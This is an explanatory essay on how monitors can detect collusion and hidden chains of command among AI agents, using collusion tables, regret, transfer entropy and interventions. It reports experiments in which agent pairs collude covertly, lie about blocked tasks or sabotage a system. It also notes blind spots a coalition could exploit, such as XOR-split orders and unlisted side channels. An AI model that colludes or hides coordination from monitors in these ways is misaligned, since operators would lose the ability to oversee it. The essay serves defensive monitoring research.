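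Winnings are a poor guide to collusion, because luck and skill affect them too. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, measured instead how each player's actions changed everyone's prospects. Their method needs a value function, an estimate at every point in the game of how much each player can expect to win. Whenever player *k* acts, the change in player *j*'s estimate goes into one cell of a collusion table:

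C(j,k) = Σ [V_j(after k's action) − V_j(before it)].

Here is their example of one hand between three players. Each column shows how one player, or the deal of the cards, affected every player.

| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

C won the hand and A and B lost, so the result alone gives no reason to suspect A and B. The table shows that C won because of the cards, and that A and B each helped the other but hurt itself and C. The paper prints C's effect on A as +2, but its totals and scores require +1.

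Mazrooei and colleagues derive two scores for each pair. Total impact is the sum of both players' effects on themselves and each other, which for A and B is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = +12. Marginal impact adds up how much better each player treated its partner than everyone else. A's play was 13 points better for B than for C, and B's play was 20 points better for A than for C, so the pair scores +33. The other two pairs have negative scores on both measures.

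To test the scores, the researchers built 14 computer players, half strong and half weak, and had every trio play a million hands of a shortened form of Texas hold'em. One strong pair and one weak pair colluded, with each colluder valuing its partner's winnings at 90% of its own. With one value function, the colluding pairs had the two highest total impact scores of all 91 pairs, at 100.6 and 38.6 thousandths of a standard opening bet per hand. The weak colluders lost money overall, so a search for suspicious profits would have missed them.

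The scores also flagged some innocent pairs. The test included poor players that always helped whoever sat on a particular side of them. Two of these accidental colluders scored 37.5 on total impact, almost level with the weak colluders, and scored higher than both real pairs on marginal impact. A collusion table measures how much one player helps another, so it can't distinguish players who agreed to collude from players who help out of bad habit. Mazrooei and colleagues present the method as a way to decide whom to investigate, not as proof of collusion.

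Skilled players are a particular problem for total impact because it counts what each player does for itself. With a different value function, five of the ten highest-scoring pairs on total impact were strong players who were not each other's partners. None of those five pairs made the top ten on marginal impact, so marginal impact is probably the better score when some honest agents are much more capable than others.

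The real colluders still stood out when each trio played 100,000 hands instead of a million. Few teams of AI agents repeat one task that often, and even fewer have a value function for that task.

### Regret and coalition advantage

Unlike poker players, who compete for a fixed pot, agents on a team usually share an objective set by their operator. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for auditing such teams. Its agents divide up software tickets, move patients and supplies around hospitals, or schedule meetings. Each task has an explicit total score made up of rewards credited to individual agents, so an auditor can calculate what an agent would have earned by choosing differently.

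An agent's regret is the reward it missed, given what everyone else did:

regretᵢ = max over i's options of rᵢ(option, others' actual choices) − rᵢ(actual choices).

Coalition advantage compares the two sides:

advantage = mean regret of the other agents − mean regret of the suspected group.

A positive value means the suspected group came closer to its best available outcome. Nakamura and colleagues also define a group as Δ-collusive if its choices lower the whole system's score by at least Δ. In practice, they compare the score with that of a normal run because the true optimum is often unknown.

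A different definition comes from game theory. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues formalised collusion between learning agents. Their "weak" version, as restated by Zeng and Rudzicz, requires that at least two colluders each earn more than in a baseline without collusion and that every victim earn less, but it does not require intent.

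These measures can disagree. In an invented example, four agents choose among five tickets worth 10, 9, 7, 3 and 2 points, and an agent that picks a ticket another agent holds earns nothing. Normally the agents take turns with the four best tickets equally often, so each averages 7.25 points per round and the team earns 29.

| What A and B do | A, B, C and D earn | Fall in team score | Coalition advantage | Weak collusion? |
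|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to take the two best tickets | 10, 9, 7, 3 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Take the two best and falsely say that the 7-point ticket is blocked | 10, 9, 3, 2 | 5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Sabotage: A takes the worst ticket and B takes none | 2, 0, 10, 9 | 8 | −6 | No |

All three measures detect the lie about the blocked ticket. C and D could each have earned 7 points but earned 3 and 2, so their regrets are 4 and 5. A and B have no regret, so the advantage is 4.5.

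Coalition advantage does not detect the agreement to take the best tickets. Regret is calculated with the others' choices held fixed, so C and D have none: once the 10- and 9-point tickets are gone, they are doing as well as they can. The team's score hasn't fallen either. Only a comparison with how the tickets are normally distributed can reveal the agreement, and it takes many rounds because somebody has to get the best ticket in any single round.

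Sabotage falls outside the definition of weak collusion, because A and B lose and their supposed victims gain. It does show up as a fall in the team's score, but two incompetent agents could cause the same fall. A coalition may have an aim other than its own reward, so a monitor that looks only for agents that gain will miss a coalition formed to make the system fail.

### A private channel for two agents

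Nakamura and colleagues used these measures to test whether agents collude without instructions. They ran teams built from 19 different models, ten times each, with one public channel. Then they repeated the runs with a private channel for two randomly chosen agents. The task prompts stayed the same, and nothing hinted that the pair should collude. In a further condition, they told the pair to maximise its joint reward. A separate judge model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

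| Change from the runs without a private channel | Channel only | Channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained coalition advantage | 11 of 19 (57.89%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 (10.53%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |

Eleven of 19 is close to chance. If the channel made no difference, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and 19 coin tosses give 11 or more heads 32% of the time. They give 15 or more only 1% of the time, so the evidence for the instruction's effect is much stronger.

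The paper reports significance tests in an appendix. Across the 19 models, the private channel alone raised coalition advantage by an average of 0.31, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19, p = 0.25). It raised the judge's score by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). For GPT-4.1-mini, the researchers expanded the test to 50 runs and found a significant gain in advantage of 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They chose this model because its gain was already high in the first ten runs, and they describe the result as exploratory.

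Slides from a *Cooperative AI seminar* on the project sort the outcomes into three types:

- **Direct collusion:** the messages look collusive and the actions benefit the group.
- **Attempted collusion:** the messages look collusive, but the actions don't work.
- **Hidden collusion:** the messages look innocent, but the actions work.

The paper is inconsistent about which type of collusion the private channel produces. Its main results describe uninstructed collusion as mostly hidden, because more models gained advantage than raised the judge's score by a full point. The appendix, which has the better evidence, calls it mostly attempted, because only the rise in the judge's score is statistically reliable.

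Even "attempted" may be too strong. The average score rose by half a point, and one version of the judge's instructions uses a score of 2 for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In the paper's sample message from an uninstructed pair, one agent claims a high-priority task that suits its skills and suggests avoiding duplicates, as a good colleague would. Three people who rated 36 of the transcripts agreed fairly well on whether collusion had occurred, but less well on whether agents had tried to manipulate others.

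A private channel also lets two agents exchange more messages, and they may choose better tickets because of the extra communication rather than the secrecy. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects. A useful control would give the same pair the same number of extra messages in public.

The evidence that coalition advantage responds to real collusion is better when agents have instructions to collude. In 40 paired runs, the pair's average advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4 when a model read the private channel and reported any coalition on the public one.

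The audits assume that the auditor knows who is in the coalition. In a real log, the monitor has to search for it, and with many possible groups, some will almost always look advantaged. One solution is to find the group by partitioning the dependence graph on half the episodes, then measure the group's gain on the other half. The framework also requires an explicit objective that divides into individual rewards. That suits ticket allocation, but few operators could write down how much each agent contributed to a good research report.

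### Agents that control shared resources

The hospital task shows how much a coalition's power depends on who is in it. Most agents in the task run a department such as radiology or surgery, and one agent, the provisioner, distributes scarce supplies. Nakamura and colleagues gave coalitions one of three aims: to gain reward while leaving the overall result unchanged, to gain reward regardless of the overall result, or to damage the overall result even if that also harmed the coalition.

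Coalitions that included the provisioner achieved these aims more reliably. When they sought reward, their own regret was 0.02 to 0.08 on a normalised scale. The whole system's regret stayed at 0.04 to 0.09, the same as with honest agents, so an operator who watched only the hospital's overall performance would have noticed nothing. Departments without the provisioner had fewer options, and their regret was 0.2 to 0.32 when they tried to gain reward covertly.

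Coalitions that set out to do damage and included the provisioner raised the system's regret to between 0.16 and 0.3, and their own results also suffered. They are real examples of the sabotage case above. Without the provisioner, departments running on GPT models raised regret to between 0.13 and 0.2, while those running on Kimi K2 barely changed it.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that agents with this much leverage need closer monitoring. That seems right, although the experiment used only five random seeds. The researchers also tuned the coalition's instructions by hand, partly to suit each role, so some of the provisioner's apparent power may come from better instructions.

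### A team that is simply better

Now suppose A and B are a declared pair, and the operator told them to take the most urgent tickets. They earn 10 and 9 points, and C and D earn 7 and 3, the same as in the row for the secret agreement. Where agents compete for a fixed supply of rewards, any pair that does well satisfies the definition of weak collusion. The definition works better in a task where good teamwork creates extra value, because a pair can gain without making anyone else worse off.

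The forum post *collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that calling something "collusion" mostly expresses disapproval. Friends who secretly plan a surprise birthday party coordinate, conceal it and act on someone without their consent, but few people would call this collusion unless the guest of honour hated the party. This is a fair description of how people use the word, and it explains why a statistic alone can't identify a coalition. But an operator can decide in advance which coordination to disapprove of. The declared organisation and the stated objective record who may coordinate and for what purpose.

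Behaviour can still help distinguish skill from favouritism. In one of the games that Zeng and Rudzicz used, players lie about their cards and the next player may challenge the lie. After two agents gained a secret channel, their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game, but a sudden improvement in play might also explain that. Their rate of challenges fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and about three-quarters of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. A monitor that can't see the messages could compare an agent's challenge rates for claims made by different players. A skilled player should challenge a likely bluff whoever makes it, while a colluder will let its partner's bluffs pass.

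This check does not work for partners whose job is to favour each other, such as two agents that share a queue of tickets. The monitor then has to rely on the declared organisation. If the operator never recorded whether the agents are allowed to divide the work, the log is not enough to determine whether they are a coalition.

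## Measuring whether one agent influences another

The mutual information between reviewers A and B is the same whether A follows B or B follows A. To find out who follows whom, a monitor has to measure influence, the causal effect of one agent's actions on another's. Agent X influences agent Y if forcing X to act differently would, in at least some circumstances, change the probability of Y's next action:

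P(Yₜ₊₁ | do(Xₜ = a), c) ≠ P(Yₜ₊₁ | do(Xₜ = b), c).

Here *a* and *b* are two actions open to X, and *c* is the circumstances. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone outside the system sets X's action instead of letting X choose. Influence in this sense doesn't require authority. For example, an agent that reports a crash influences every agent that reacts to the report.

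A log usually contains only the actions that agents chose for themselves, so a monitor that can't experiment has to use prediction as a substitute for causation.

### Predicting one agent from another's past

The simplest substitute is lagged correlation. The monitor shifts one agent's record by τ steps and correlates it with the other's:

C(τ) = correlation of Xₜ with Yₜ₊τ.

If the correlation is highest when Y's record trails X's by two steps, X tends to act first. But two agents that are both busy every morning will have correlated records at many lags, even if neither affects the other.

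The economist Clive Granger proposed a stricter test, which allows for Y's own habits. X "Granger-causes" Y if X's past improves predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past can do. In the usual linear version, an analyst fits two regressions, adding more past steps if needed:

Yₜ₊₁ = α + βYₜ + e
Yₜ₊₁ = α′ + β′Yₜ + γXₜ + e′

The score is ln[var(e) / var(e′)]. It is zero if X's past doesn't reduce the prediction errors at all.

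Schreiber's *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) introduced transfer entropy, which applies the same idea without assuming straight-line relationships. With one past step for each agent, it is

T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ, Xₜ)
= Σ p(yₜ₊₁, yₜ, xₜ) · log₂ [ p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ, xₜ) / p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ) ].

Each H is an observer's remaining uncertainty, in bits, about Y's next action after seeing the quantities to the right of the bar. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) describes transfer entropy as a nonlinear version of Granger causality. The two are equivalent for Gaussian variables.

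Neither is causal in the sense defined above. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) notes that Pearl puts Granger causality on the lowest rung of his causal hierarchy, which covers only association.

### A copier and a hidden scheduler

Suppose X and Y each choose 0 or 1 once a minute. X tosses a fair coin. Y repeats X's last choice 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time. Y's own last choice doesn't help to predict its next one, so an observer starts with one full bit of uncertainty. Seeing X's last choice reduces that to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. X's next choice is a coin toss whatever Y did. So

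T(X→Y) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and
T(Y→X) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

The other two measures are also correct in this case. The correlation is 0.8 at a lag of one minute and zero at every other lag, and adding X's previous choice to the Granger regression removes 64% of the variance. The mutual information between choices made in the same minute is zero, so a monitor that compared only simultaneous actions would find nothing.

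Now suppose that Y never sees X. A scheduler that isn't in the log tosses the coin and sends the result to both agents, but X receives it one minute before Y does. X always obeys, and Y obeys 90% of the time.

| | Y copies X | A scheduler instructs both |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation at a one-minute lag | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| T(X→Y) | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| T(Y→X) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Chance that Y chooses 1 after someone forces X to choose 1 | 90% | 50% |

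The two arrangements produce every possible log with the same probability, so no statistic computed from the log can distinguish them, however much data is collected. Schreiber faced the same problem with recordings of a sleeping patient. Transfer entropy was larger from heart rate to breathing than in the other direction, but he pointed out that both could be responding to a common external trigger.

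If the monitor obtains the scheduler's instructions, it can condition on them, as Schreiber recommends for a known common driver. This works only if X sometimes disobeys them. When X always obeys, its choices add no information beyond the scheduler's instructions, so the conditional transfer entropy is zero even if Y copies X. If X disobeys one time in ten, the conditional transfer entropy is 0.21 bits when Y copies X and zero when Y follows the scheduler.

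Transfer entropy can also miss influence. If X alternates between 0 and 1 and Y copies it, Y's past already predicts its next choice, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is zero. Schreiber considers zero the right answer here, because no new information passes between the two. But a monitor may therefore measure almost no transfer entropy from a hidden leader who gives the same order at nine every morning.

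### Scoring leaders in groups

To rank the members of a group, an analyst can subtract the influence each one receives from the influence it exerts. Basak, Sattari and colleagues (2020), in *An information-theoretic approach to infer the underlying interaction domain among elements*, use the average net transfer entropy of agent *i* among *N* agents,

χᵢ = [1 / (N − 1)] · Σⱼ [T(i→j) − T(j→i)],

and classify an agent as a leader if its score is above a threshold. Suppose a third agent, Z, copies Y's last choice 90% of the time. X then scores 0.27, Y scores 0 and Z scores −0.27. That ranking is correct, but Y, which relays X's choices to Z, has the same score as an agent that never interacts with anyone. A monitor should therefore keep the incoming and outgoing amounts as well as the difference.

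Basak and colleagues tested the score on simulated particles that adjust their direction to match their neighbours'. Leaders had only slightly more weight than followers, 1.05 compared with 1. The score separated the two better when the recordings were longer, and earlier work had shown that it also improves when the analysis includes only moments when the particles are close enough to interact. For example, if Y is in contact with X half the time, copying it perfectly during contact and acting at random otherwise, the transfer entropy is 1 bit during contact and 0.19 bits over the whole record. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to analyse only the periods when two agents share a task or a channel.

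Leaders may stand out more by how little they respond to others. Sun, Rossi and colleagues (2014), in *Information Transfer in Swarms with Leaders*, simulated a swarm in which 15% of the members were covert leaders. The leaders favoured moving right, but the other members responded to them as they did to anyone else, and an observer couldn't pick them out by eye. As the swarm formed a moving disk, the leaders received markedly less transfer entropy than the followers. This makes sense because a leader acts partly on information that its neighbours don't have.

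However, Sun and colleagues knew who the leaders were and used this to estimate separate probabilities for leaders and followers. Finding a difference between two known groups, as they did, is easier than finding unknown leaders in a log. An agent that ignores everyone will also receive little information, whether or not anyone follows it.

Lagged correlation has had more success on real animals. Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, fitted homing pigeons with GPS loggers and recorded 15 flights by flocks of up to ten birds. For each pair, they calculated how well one bird's direction of flight matched the other's a moment later,

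Cᵢⱼ(τ) = ⟨ vᵢ(t) · vⱼ(t + τ) ⟩,

where the brackets mean an average over time, and took the delay τ at which the match was best. If bird *j* matched bird *i* best after a delay, they drew an arrow from *i* to *j*. About 63% of pairs had a clear direction, with an average delay of 0.37 seconds. In 12 of the 15 flights the arrows formed no loops, which would have been very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). Researchers still use this method. *Entropy-production cost limits hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks* (2026) averages each bird's delays to rank its influence.

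A common cause could also produce delays. A pigeon that recognises a landmark sooner will turn sooner, and will look like a leader even if no other bird is watching it. Nagy and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, because in all four homing flights birds responded faster to a partner that they saw mainly with their left eye, and a landmark wouldn't obviously cause that pattern. A monitor could run a similar check on agents by testing whether Y's delay behind X changes when Y gains or loses access to X's output. Without such a check, a fast model will seem to lead a slow one whenever both respond to the same tickets.

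The result also depends on the timescale the analyst chooses. Garland, Berdahl and colleagues (2018), in *Anatomy of Leadership in Collective Behaviour*, give the example of migrating caribou, where older animals may guide the long route while pregnant or nursing females steer the herd towards food along the way. If the time lag is too short, the followers haven't reacted yet, and if it is too long, every animal seems about equally influential. A team of agents may likewise have one member that sets the day's plan and another that triggers each step.

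### When two agents act as one cause

Transfer entropy works on pairs of time series. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) argue in *Information Flows?* that this makes it unsuitable for measuring information flow. Their examples use exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match.

In their first example, X tosses a coin at every step and Yₜ₊₁ = Xₜ ⊕ Yₜ. Predicting Y's next value requires both records, and X's record alone is useless. The transfer entropy from X to Y is still one bit, which suggests that X supplies all the information about Y's next value. An analyst who looked at X's record first and then Y's would instead attribute the whole bit to Y's past.

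The mistake is to think of conditioning as subtraction. In terms of the decomposition that Riedl applied to the number-guessing agents, conditioning on Y's past removes the redundant information, but it adds the synergistic information:

T(X→Y) = unique to X + synergistic.

This example poses little problem for a monitor. Forcing X to change its choice always changes what Y does next, so transfer entropy correctly detects that X influences Y, even if it misattributes the information.

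In the other example, which is worse, agents X and Y each choose their actions by coin toss, and a third agent, Z, follows the rule Zₜ₊₁ = Xₜ ⊕ Yₜ. Changing either X's or Y's action alone always changes Z's next action, but the transfer entropy from each to Z is zero. A monitor that drew arrows from pairwise scores would show three unconnected agents. Two leaders could use the same rule to split an order into two parts that each look like random noise.

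Conditioning on the second leader solves this case, because the transfer entropy from X to Z given Y's past is one bit. But the monitor then has to test triples, and 20 agents have 3,420 combinations of one target and two sources, compared with 380 ordered pairs. Larger combinations quickly become impractical because the data needed grows exponentially with the number of agents in the condition, as Sattari, Basak and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion*. They recommend splitting each pair's transfer entropy into an intrinsic part, which comes from the source alone, and a synergistic part. This prevents some misreadings of a positive score, but it can't detect influence in a pair whose score is zero.

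### Influence or similarity

Agents that work together are often similar to begin with, which makes it hard to tell whether one influences another. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with a parent's question: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey did, or because both are thrill-seekers who became friends through a love of roller coasters.

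They argue that Joey's past behaviour is evidence of how much of a thrill-seeker he is and, because he and Ian are friends, of how much of one Ian is. Ian's character affects what he does next, so Joey's past behaviour helps to predict Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no effect on him. Controlling for Ian's own past behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because it is only a partial guide to his character.

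Some researchers had hoped to get around this by using one-sided friendships, but these give only weak evidence of influence when the people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should make Joey's past predict Ian's future better than Ian's past predicts Joey's. Shalizi and Thomas found the same difference in about 77% of 5,000 simulations of 400-person networks in which nobody influenced anyone else.

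Friends also tend to share surroundings, and *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats this common cause as a separate source of error.

Posts in a group of AI agents can become more alike without the agents picking up one another's language. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied about 179,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Over 18 weeks, posts within the average topical forum became more alike, while the platform as a whole became more varied. This happened because newcomers already wrote like the forums they joined, and agents whose posts fitted in stayed active longer. Agents that stayed for a long time did not converge.

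Shalizi and Thomas show that an analyst can separate influence from similarity by observing either the traits that drive behaviour or the traits that decide who is connected to whom. An operator of AI agents can't list everything that makes two models similar, but it often wrote the rule that assigns agents to tasks, which gives it an advantage over sociologists. If it assigns partners at random, similarity can't explain why partners act more alike than other pairs do. The operator loses this advantage when agents choose their own partners.

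### Short logs, many actions and uneven timing

Transfer entropy needs a lot of data, because the score that unrelated agents get by chance can be large. If each agent has *m* roughly equally common actions and the log covers *N* steps, that score averages about

m(m − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits.

With two possible actions and 200 steps, the chance score is a negligible 0.007 bits. With 20 possible actions, the log must have about 52,000 steps to bring the chance score down to 0.1 bits, and conditioning on a third agent raises the required number to more than a million. Nagy and colleagues had 580,000 GPS positions for their pigeons, but a team of agents may finish its task in a few hundred actions.

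A permutation test can correct for the chance score. The monitor shifts X's whole record by a random amount of time, which preserves each agent's habits but breaks the alignment between the two agents' records. This prevents false alarms from short logs but doesn't make weak influence easier to detect. The monitor can also merge actions into a few broad types, such as messages, reads and writes, but this may erase the distinction that conveys an order.

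Messages are harder still, because almost every message is new. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how likely a person's next post is, with and without another person's recent posts as context. The improvement in prediction serves as a transfer entropy. The method needs the text of the posts, which a monitor often won't have.

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for detecting attacks that spread from agent to agent. The system compresses agents' behaviour into short numerical summaries and estimates a conditional transfer entropy for each of four channels: messages, shared memory, tools and execution. It reportedly adds less than 1% to running time. The paper calls the result "causal" but defines this as predictive information beyond the target's own history, so a hidden scheduler directing both agents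 could still make one appear to influence the other.

CASPIAN also limits the search to pairs of agents that have some channel between them. This is sensible because one agent's output has to reach another, at least indirectly, before it can have any effect. But a list of known channels will leave out any side channel the agents have found for themselves.

Timing causes both false positives and false negatives. The formulas assume that all agents act in regular steps, but a real agent may take two seconds over one action and ten minutes over the next. If the log in the copying example had kept only every second minute, transfer entropy would be zero in both directions, because the choices that Y copied would all be missing. *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) cites an estimator that works directly with the times of irregular events, such as the firing of nerve cells. This seems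 to suit agent logs better than dividing the day into equal slots.

### Settling the question by intervening

An intervention sets X's action independently of whatever would normally have caused it. In the scheduler example, the monitor could replace X's choice with its own coin toss in a few randomly chosen minutes. Y will match the coin 90% of the time if it copies X, but only half the time if both agents take orders from the scheduler. With a dozen replacements, the monitor would detect the copying about nine times in ten, at a false-positive rate below 5%.

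Weaker influence takes many more replacements to detect. If Y matched the coin 55% of the time, the monitor would need about 780 replacements for an 80% chance of detecting the influence.

The monitor must choose at random when to intervene. If it removes X only when the team looks suspicious, whatever made the team look suspicious may also explain how Y behaves afterwards. The main kinds of intervention test slightly different things.

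| Intervention | What it tests | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delay X's actions by random amounts | Whether Y waits for X | Y may need X's finished work, with no order involved |
| Remove X | Whether Y behaves differently without X | X's share of the work goes undone, or another agent takes over its role |
| Replace X with a standard agent | Whether Y responds to what X in particular does | The replacement may do the job better or worse |

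Checking what changes when an agent is removed comes closest to testing for what people usually mean by a leader. Garland and colleagues define a target-driven leader as an individual that deliberately steers a group towards a goal the group would not reach without that individual.

Interventions can also miss influence. If two agents would give the same order, removing one changes nothing. In the second exclusive-or example, replacing X's choice with a coin toss leaves Z's average behaviour unchanged, because Y's coin toss hides the effect. To detect X's influence there, the monitor has to compare Z's actions with X's and Y's together, or rerun the same moment with Y's choice held fixed.

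Repeating a moment is possible when the operator has saved the agents' state, and it avoids disrupting real work. Several recent methods do this, mostly to find out why a task failed:

- *EDGE* (2026) rewrites one faulty step, holds every tool's output at its original value and reruns what follows. This isolates effects that pass through the agents' reasoning, but it would miss an order that one agent passed to another through a shared file.
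- *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lets the agent choose again at one step and measures how the outcomes shift. An agent that gives the same order every time would seem to have no influence, because choosing again never produces a different order.
- C3, a method that *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes, holds the history fixed and tries alternative messages from one agent. That is the closest match to the definition of influence used here.

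Reruns can also test links inferred from messages. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used a language-based analyser to identify which points in one agent's output supported another's. Rerunning the receiving agent without the supporting text confirmed 149 of 160 links, or 93.1%. A monitor that can read the messages may therefore be able to use the links it finds there to choose which reruns to pay for.

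The number of reruns grows quickly because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so every condition needs several. With three reruns per condition, testing all 380 ordered pairs among 20 agents, each with and without the suspected influence, would take 2,280 reruns for a single decision. Removing one agent at a time and observing all the others takes only 63 reruns of the whole team, including three with nobody removed, but it cannot separate direct influence from influence that passes through intermediaries. Live interventions use less computing power, but they delay real work and may alert the agents. They are also impossible when the suspected leader belongs to another company.

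### Experiments on language-model agents

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran a removal experiment on debates. Three copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and then answered again. In the control condition, each copy reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers. The control is essential because models often change their answers just from thinking again, which would look like persuasion in a transcript.

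To find out at what point agents changed their minds, the researchers also took the responses in which an agent had switched to a new answer, went back to the point before it had written any reasoning, and forced it to answer there. The table gives the share of cases in which it already chose the new answer.

| Model | After reading the others | Reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
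| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half or more of the switches during debate, then, the new answer was already the agent's most likely choice before it wrote its reasons. Those reasons may mislead a monitor that uses them to find out what changed the agent's mind.

Batra and colleagues then altered the messages. Giving Qwen only another agent's answer multiplied its odds of switching to that answer by about 1.8, while giving it the reasoning without the answer multiplied them by about 3.7. The researchers also presented another agent's text, word for word, as the recipient's own earlier opinion. This multiplied the odds of choosing the answer in that text by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. An agent that could write into another's memory might therefore influence it more than one that sends it messages.

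This kind of influence makes agents much less independent. On questions where the three agents had disagreed at first, they were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, by the same formula that gave about two for the nine judges. Agents that reconsidered alone were still worth 1.70 to 2.10. The exact figures may not carry over to larger systems, because the experiment used a single debate format and three small models, with about 8 to 10 billion parameters each.

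*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests which model's view prevails when a team mixes different models. The researchers had 24 agents play a game in which they gradually settle on one of three meaningless labels. Eight agents ran on each of three models from the same family, one large, one medium and one small. The researchers filled each agent's memory with the label assigned to its model. At every step, a randomly chosen speaker said a label and a randomly chosen listener added it to its memory. Because the pairings were random, similar agents were not especially likely to meet.

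The strongest model's label won most often in all seven families tested. In games between two models, the stronger one won 67% to 83% of the time across four families, compared with 50% expected by chance. Three models of similar size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of their games, which is close to an even split. The stronger models also gave up much less of their own label during the games, similar to how Sun and colleagues' covert leaders responded less to their neighbours.

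Nobody had put the stronger models in charge, and the agents' instructions didn't mention reaching agreement. So when a monitor ranks a team of different models by influence, the most capable model will probably rank near the top. Before treating that model as a hidden leader, the monitor should check whether it ranks as high in teams that have the same mix of models but no hidden leader.

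## Telling command from other kinds of influence

An agent can't command others unless its actions can change theirs, so command requires influence. Influence includes unused authority, such as a veto an agent has never exercised, because using the veto would change what the others do. A log will contain no trace of that veto. Garland and colleagues point out that every inference method will miss a leader that could steer its group but never does.

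Most influence is not command, though. During the caribou migration, a dominant male may strongly influence others by herding females and driving off rivals, but he doesn't lead the migration. Garland and colleagues also describe a simulated line of animals in which each follows only the one ahead, while all of them avoid colliding. Transfer entropy would show every animal leading every other. Agents that avoid editing the same file at the same time could likewise falsely appear to lead one another.

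To identify a chain of command, a monitor therefore needs evidence of assignment and compliance as well as influence.

### Five marks of command

Five observable signs could help a monitor decide whether agent X commands agent Y. This proposed test has not been validated, and each sign can mislead on its own.

The first is compliance that leaves the agent worse off. An order, unlike good advice, may not benefit the agent that follows it. In the ticket example, if C gives up a 7-point ticket at A's request and takes the 3-point one, it loses 4 points. A single loss could be a favour that A will return, or C may have believed a lie about the ticket. Repeated losses with no favour in return are harder to explain in those ways. A bigger difficulty is that developers train language models to be helpful, so an agent may accept requests from anyone, even when complying leaves it worse off.

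The monitor should also check whether Y obeys other senders. Suppose Y does what X asks in 18 of 20 cases and what other agents ask in 6 of 20. If the sender made no difference, a gap at least that large in X's favour would occur about once in 8,000 times. X may make more sensible requests, which the monitor can test by replaying one of them under another agent's name. If Y now refuses, its compliance depends on who is asking. Even then, Y may comply because X has been right before, rather than because X has authority over it.

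Waiting for approval is easier to detect without message content. An agent that needs permission will often prepare its work, stop, and continue only after a message arrives. If the monitor delays agent X's messages by five minutes and agent Y also resumes work five minutes later, Y is waiting for something from X. Y may need a file that X produces, but if Y already has everything it needs and uses nothing of X's, approval is a better explanation.

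Y may also delegate part of the work to a third agent, Z. (Agents in the July 2026 OpenAI incident assigned work to one another.) In a trace, Y's messages to Z would cluster shortly after X's messages to Y. Spreading news can produce the same timing, but agents usually pass on news whole, while a delegated job tends to be split into parts, with results returning along the same route. The monitor should therefore check whether Z sends results back to Y, and Y to X.

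The last mark of command is that the role survives when its holder is replaced. To test this, the operator can put a different model behind X's name, then put X's original model behind a new name. If Y keeps obeying the name, Y is responding to a role or a reputation. If Y obeys the original model under its new name instead, Y may be responding to the quality of the messages, as in the label game, where stronger models usually prevailed although nobody had put them in charge. Some real commanders would fail this test because others obey them personally, so failing it is weak evidence against command.

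To test whether an agent complies to its own disadvantage or obeys a particular sender, a monitor needs to know something about what X asked. It can look for the other signs of command mostly in times, senders, recipients and file accesses.

### Five agents that can look like commanders

The table shows which marks to expect from five kinds of agent that influence others but may have no authority over them.

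| Agent | Compliance at a cost | Obedience to this sender only | Waiting | Delegation onwards | Role survives replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of useful facts | No | No | Sometimes | No | If the new source is as accurate |
| Broker | If the original sender has authority | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First mover | No | No | No | No | No |
| Scheduler | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
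| Resource gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | If the new agent controls the resource |

The publisher is fairly easy to rule out as a source of commands. Agents act on its price feed because the prices are useful, and they would act on the same prices from another source.

A broker carries messages between agents that have no direct contact, so it may appear to give orders when it is only relaying them. The monitor can compare the requests the broker sends after receiving a message with those it seems to start itself. If other agents carry out the first kind and ignore the second, the authority belongs to whoever is sending messages to the broker.

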